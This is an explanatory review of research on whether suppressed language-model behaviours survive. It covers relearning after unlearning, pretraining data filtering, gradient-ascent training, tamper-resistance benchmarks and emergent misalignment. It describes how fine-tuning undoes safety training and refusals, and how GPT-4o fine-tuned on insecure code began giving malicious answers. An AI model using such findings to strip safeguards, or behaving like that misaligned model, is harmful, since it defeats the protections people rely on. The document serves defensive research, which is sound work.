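Small models relearned a suppressed behaviour faster than a control model learned it for the first time, so some of the behaviour must have survived the suppression. But good behaviour also returns quickly after harmful training, so fast relearning is not specific to prohibitions. Training a model against a subject during pretraining can make that subject about twenty times harder to learn than if it had just been left out.

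### Why relearning needs a control model

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop writing limericks, and 50 steps of further training bring them back. To judge how much of the ability survived, we need to know how many steps a model that had never seen a limerick would take to learn to write them. If it would take 60, the suppression removed nearly all of the ability, but if it would take 5,000, most of the ability survived.

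The two models should also start at the same level of performance. Relearning is often measured after unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that gains from relearning are hard to interpret when models start with different accuracies. A model that rises from 60% to 80% has gained less than one that rises from 10% to 50%, but it still shows more of the forbidden behaviour. The paper therefore also compares versions that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

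Another test avoids the question of speed by using training data that leaves out the forbidden material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses as its control a model retrained without the data that the unlearned models were supposed to forget. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning won't make the control produce that data, because it never saw it. Unlearned models do tend to recover the data after such fine-tuning, so they must have kept it.

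### Models that stopped writing plot twists

Jain and colleagues made a comparison of the first kind with models of 91 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Each story came with a list of features, such as "Dialogue" or "Twist", so the models learned to write stories with the features a prompt asked for. The researchers then fine-tuned copies to stop writing twists, in three ways:

1. They removed every story with a twist from the training data.
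2. They did the same, then replaced the label for another feature, foreshadowing, with "Twist".
3. They removed the twist stories, then added the label "Twist" to stories that had none.

Finally, they trained all the copies on stories with twists, alongside a control model that had seen no twist stories in pretraining. Only the third method brought the rate of twists down to the control's level, so only it allows a fair comparison. The researchers used it at two learning rates, which set how large each training step is:

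| Model | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models wrote twists more often than the control after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

Each of these percentages probably comes from only about 16 stories, since nearly all the figures that Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one-sixteenth. If so, the suppressed models led the control after 30 steps by seven or nine stories to five, which could easily be chance. Their lead after 300 steps, 11 or 13 to seven, is more convincing. Loss on twist stories, a less noisy measure, also favours the suppressed models, whose loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

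The other two methods had not removed the behaviour. Before any relearning, those models still wrote twists 31 to 69% of the time when asked. This is unsurprising for the models whose training just stopped including twist stories, because nothing in it discouraged twists.

The third method may have worked by teaching the model to ignore the word "Twist" in a prompt. The model could then have kept its full ability to write twists and lost only the link between that ability and the label. Relearning would restore the link, without having to reverse a learned rule against writing twists. The control had more to learn, since it presumably had to learn both what the label meant and what a twist was.

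The suppressed models could still recognise twists. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, a linear classifier could detect a twist in a story from the models' activations almost as well as before.

### Whether a wrapper is a negation

In the counting experiments, a small model fine-tuned to count *b* often did so by counting *a* and adding one. To find the part that added one, Jain and colleagues ranked neurons by how much removing each should help the model count *a* again. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons recovered the old ability, and the new one declined. In another model, whose counting program the researchers had written directly into the weights, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60%.

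This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can leave an old ability intact behind a small, removable change. The change adds one to the original answer, so to undo it, a model has to subtract one or stop adding it. This differs from a negation because applying the change twice gives an answer that is two too high instead of the original one.

Reverse fine-tuning restored perfect counting of *a* in 100 to 3,000 steps. A baseline model that had only ever learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery was fastest in models that had seen many examples of counting *b* in pretraining. These models could amplify that ability and leave their ability to count *a* alone, rather than add a wrapper. The clearest cases of a wrapper were models that had seen few examples of counting *b* and relied on the count of *a* instead. They took the full 3,000 steps, only a third fewer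 than the baseline.

The researchers also tried something closer to a prohibition, training models to give a wrong answer, the number of *b*s, whenever the task was to count *a*s. Reverse fine-tuning restored the right answer about as quickly as it had in the other fine-tuned models, so training directly against the old behaviour made little difference to how easily it could be restored.

In some cases the model could still perform the behaviour without relearning it. One version had learned three cues for the same counting task. After the researchers fine-tuned it to count *b* when given one of these cues, it could no longer count *a* with that cue. It still counted *a* perfectly with either of the other two, if counting *b* had come up often enough in pretraining.

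The learning rate used in fine-tuning affected whether a model recovered its old ability more than training it against the old task did. The hand-built model recovered the ability after fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, even when the relearning steps were very small, but not after fine-tuning at a rate ten times higher. Suppressed abilities survive in these experiments partly because fine-tuning normally takes small steps.

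### Leaving the material out

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning something by filtering it out of the pretraining data. A model that never learned the behaviour, which is the control in relearning experiments, then serves as a safeguard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes safety fine-tuning as a wrapper over capabilities that remain, and data filtering as one response to this problem.

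In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then asked the models questions about related but less dangerous biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

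The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations.

The two kinds of model differed even more clearly when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working in the other models. The articles had nothing in particular to do with biological threats, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept most of their knowledge of these threats.

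Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and one of their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Good training data may be harder to obtain than the computing time. The filtered models could also answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

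Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning more directly, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical text each had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern.

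At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens removed from every document needed 13 times as many tokens to learn medicine as the unlearned model needed to relearn it. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. This second model had probably learned some medicine already, because the document filter would have missed medical phrases in documents about other things. How fast relearning looks therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the subject was removed from the control's training data. Someone who compared the unlearned model only with the second model might conclude that unlearning had worked almost as well as never teaching the subject.

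Before relearning, the unlearned model was also much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, but it improved almost immediately once fine-tuning began. Poor performance after suppression therefore doesn't reliably show how much of an ability is left.

Rathi and Radford also taught their chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed learned this best, refusing health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model with no noticeable increase in refusals of general questions. The researchers suggest that it had learned to distinguish subjects it had trained on from those it hadn't. A model can evidently learn to refuse questions it couldn't have answered well anyway, so learning to refuse does not require an intact behaviour to suppress.

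### Training with the sign reversed

The most literal way to train a model not to do something is to reverse the sign of its training. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ − η∇L

where L is the model's error on some text, ∇L is the change that would increase that error fastest, and η is the step size. To make the model worse at predicting the text, one can instead use

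θ ← θ + cη∇L

where c sets how strong the reversed step is. This is called gradient ascent.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mixed such steps into pretraining. They first removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary steps on the rest, they took one reversed step on some of the medical text they had removed. They compared the resulting models with filtering alone and with filtering followed by RMU. The table gives the millions of tokens of medical text that each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text:

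| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the models trained with reversed steps needed about twenty times as many tokens to relearn medical knowledge as the filtered models. They should have relearned faster than the filtered models if reversed training had left the knowledge intact and only suppressed its use. A negated training signal is therefore clearly not always easy to undo. Unlearning after pretraining increased the training needed for relearning by only about half, and its effect hardly changed with model size.

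But this is weaker evidence against the single-negation claim than it looks, because the claim is about suppressing something a model can already do. With most medical text filtered out, these models had little medical ability in the first place. The comparison with RMU also changes both the method and when the researchers applied it.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi found that relearning was harder when reversed training started 60% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. In the largest of these models, though, the early start did less damage to other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in pretraining may not yet represent medicine separately from related subjects, so reversed steps damage both.

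The damage was fairly well confined to medicine. In the largest model, the error on medical questions rose by 4.09 relative to an unfiltered model, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. For biology, the closest subject meant to be preserved, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44.

The protection was also small in absolute terms. The largest model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of its pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned for longer, the model no longer did better on medical questions than one trained with medical tokens removed.

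### Knowledge and willingness

Unlike medicine, refusal depends mostly on willingness rather than factual knowledge. A model needs no rare knowledge to help write a scam email, for example. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise scientific knowledge but poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

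Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A willingness to comply doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model could learn it from any text in which someone answers a question. This is speculation, but it fits the results.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that removing harmful text can make a model less safe. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models saw only safe text. For others, they added safety data, including refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text that explained the risks. Before any fine-tuning, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful prompts.

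This is a problem for any attempt to measure how fast a model relearns to comply with harmful requests. The obvious control is a model that has never seen anyone comply with one, but such a model may comply readily because it has learned to be helpful in general. So if a few examples undo a model's refusals, part of the reason may be that a helpful model needs to learn little more to comply with harmful requests. The plot twist experiment doesn't have this problem, because its control seldom wrote twists before training.

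*TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, some of them protected against it, and found current defences largely unsuccessful. It also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The version that seemed to resist tampering better differed between the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so post-training does not appear to make models consistently easier or harder to change.

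### Training on what to do instead

If prohibitions are fragile because they only teach a model what not to do, teaching it what to do instead should make the training harder to undo. A fair test would use the same requests to train one model only to refuse and another only to do something safer, making sure that both avoided the forbidden behaviour equally often. It would then measure how much further training was needed to restore the behaviour in each model. None of the studies described here makes that comparison, though several provide relevant evidence.

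Sam and colleagues' refusal examples include a brief reason for declining the request and sometimes a safe alternative. Adding safety data after the first fifth of pretraining worked well, both for base models and after further training on maths problems. But the models learned from the refusals, explanations, alternatives and rewritten texts together, so we can't tell whether the alternatives helped. Further training on maths problems is also a milder test than training on harmful examples.

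Jain and colleagues' wrong-answer experiment also taught the model an alternative behaviour, counting *b* instead of *a*. The old behaviour came back about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, so the alternative offered no special protection in this experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite documents about biological threats with false information, then included the false versions late in pretraining. Filtered models trained on these documents seemed to relearn the real subject slightly more slowly, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often increased the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models ways of guessing the right answers, and that documents written one at a time did not give the models a coherent false belief.

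Training a model to do something, rather than not to do it, doesn't by itself make the training last. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary skills rather than prohibitions. In one experiment they pretrained small models on web text, trained them on text about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had seen part of the music text during pretraining. Straight after the music training, these models were no better at music than the others, but they forgot less of it after the chemistry fine-tuning.

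When Feng and colleagues moved some of the music text into pretraining without changing the total amount, the models were worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training, so the benefit did not come just from seeing more music. They found similar patterns with instruction following and in models of about a billion parameters. So a skill that a model learns only at the end of training is also fragile, much as elasticity would predict. Refusal training usually comes at the end, and its timing, rather than the fact that it teaches a model not to do something, could explain some of its fragility.

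These differences don't show up until someone trains the model further. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), three models with different safety training all resisted nearly every direct harmful request. Anyone comparing refusals with alternatives would therefore need to test the models both before and after further training.

### Restoring good behaviour

Studies of emergent misalignment suggest that behaviour a model learned through ordinary positive examples is no harder to reverse than a prohibition. This would be evidence against the idea that negation makes prohibitions especially easy to undo.

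In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Removing the bad behaviour took about a fiftieth as many examples as the researchers had used to create it.

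The repair worked almost as well with data from a different subject. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of answers were misaligned. Neither dataset was about misalignment, so the repair did not require examples of the model declining to be malicious.

On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original levels after 180 steps of repair. At the end, the model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the general misalignment while leaving more of the learned tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues say their result applies only to this kind of misalignment.

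Models can relearn refusals with just as little training. Guo and colleagues weakened chat models' refusals by training them on harmless data, then found that ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones and brought the success rate of harmful requests down to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

If fine-tuning turns a single trained prohibition off and on, that could explain the restored refusals, but it can't easily explain emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Its misalignment can't have come from removing a trained prohibition, because it never had one.

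Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers also found a single "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced the misalignment. It is most active on text spoken by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. Nine other features had similar effects. One of them responds to sarcastic descriptions of "what not to do" and is about the closest of the ten to a negation.

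The researchers think that models acquire these personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them. If so, one component can control much of a model's behaviour, and a little training can change that behaviour even if no prohibition was trained in first. The refusal direction could be another such component.

The speed of these repairs also needs a control. GPT-4o was well behaved before the researchers made it misaligned, so training on secure code may only have restored its earlier behaviour. To find out how much of the repair was recovery, one could use the same 120 examples to train a misaligned model that had never been well behaved, and see whether it improved as quickly.
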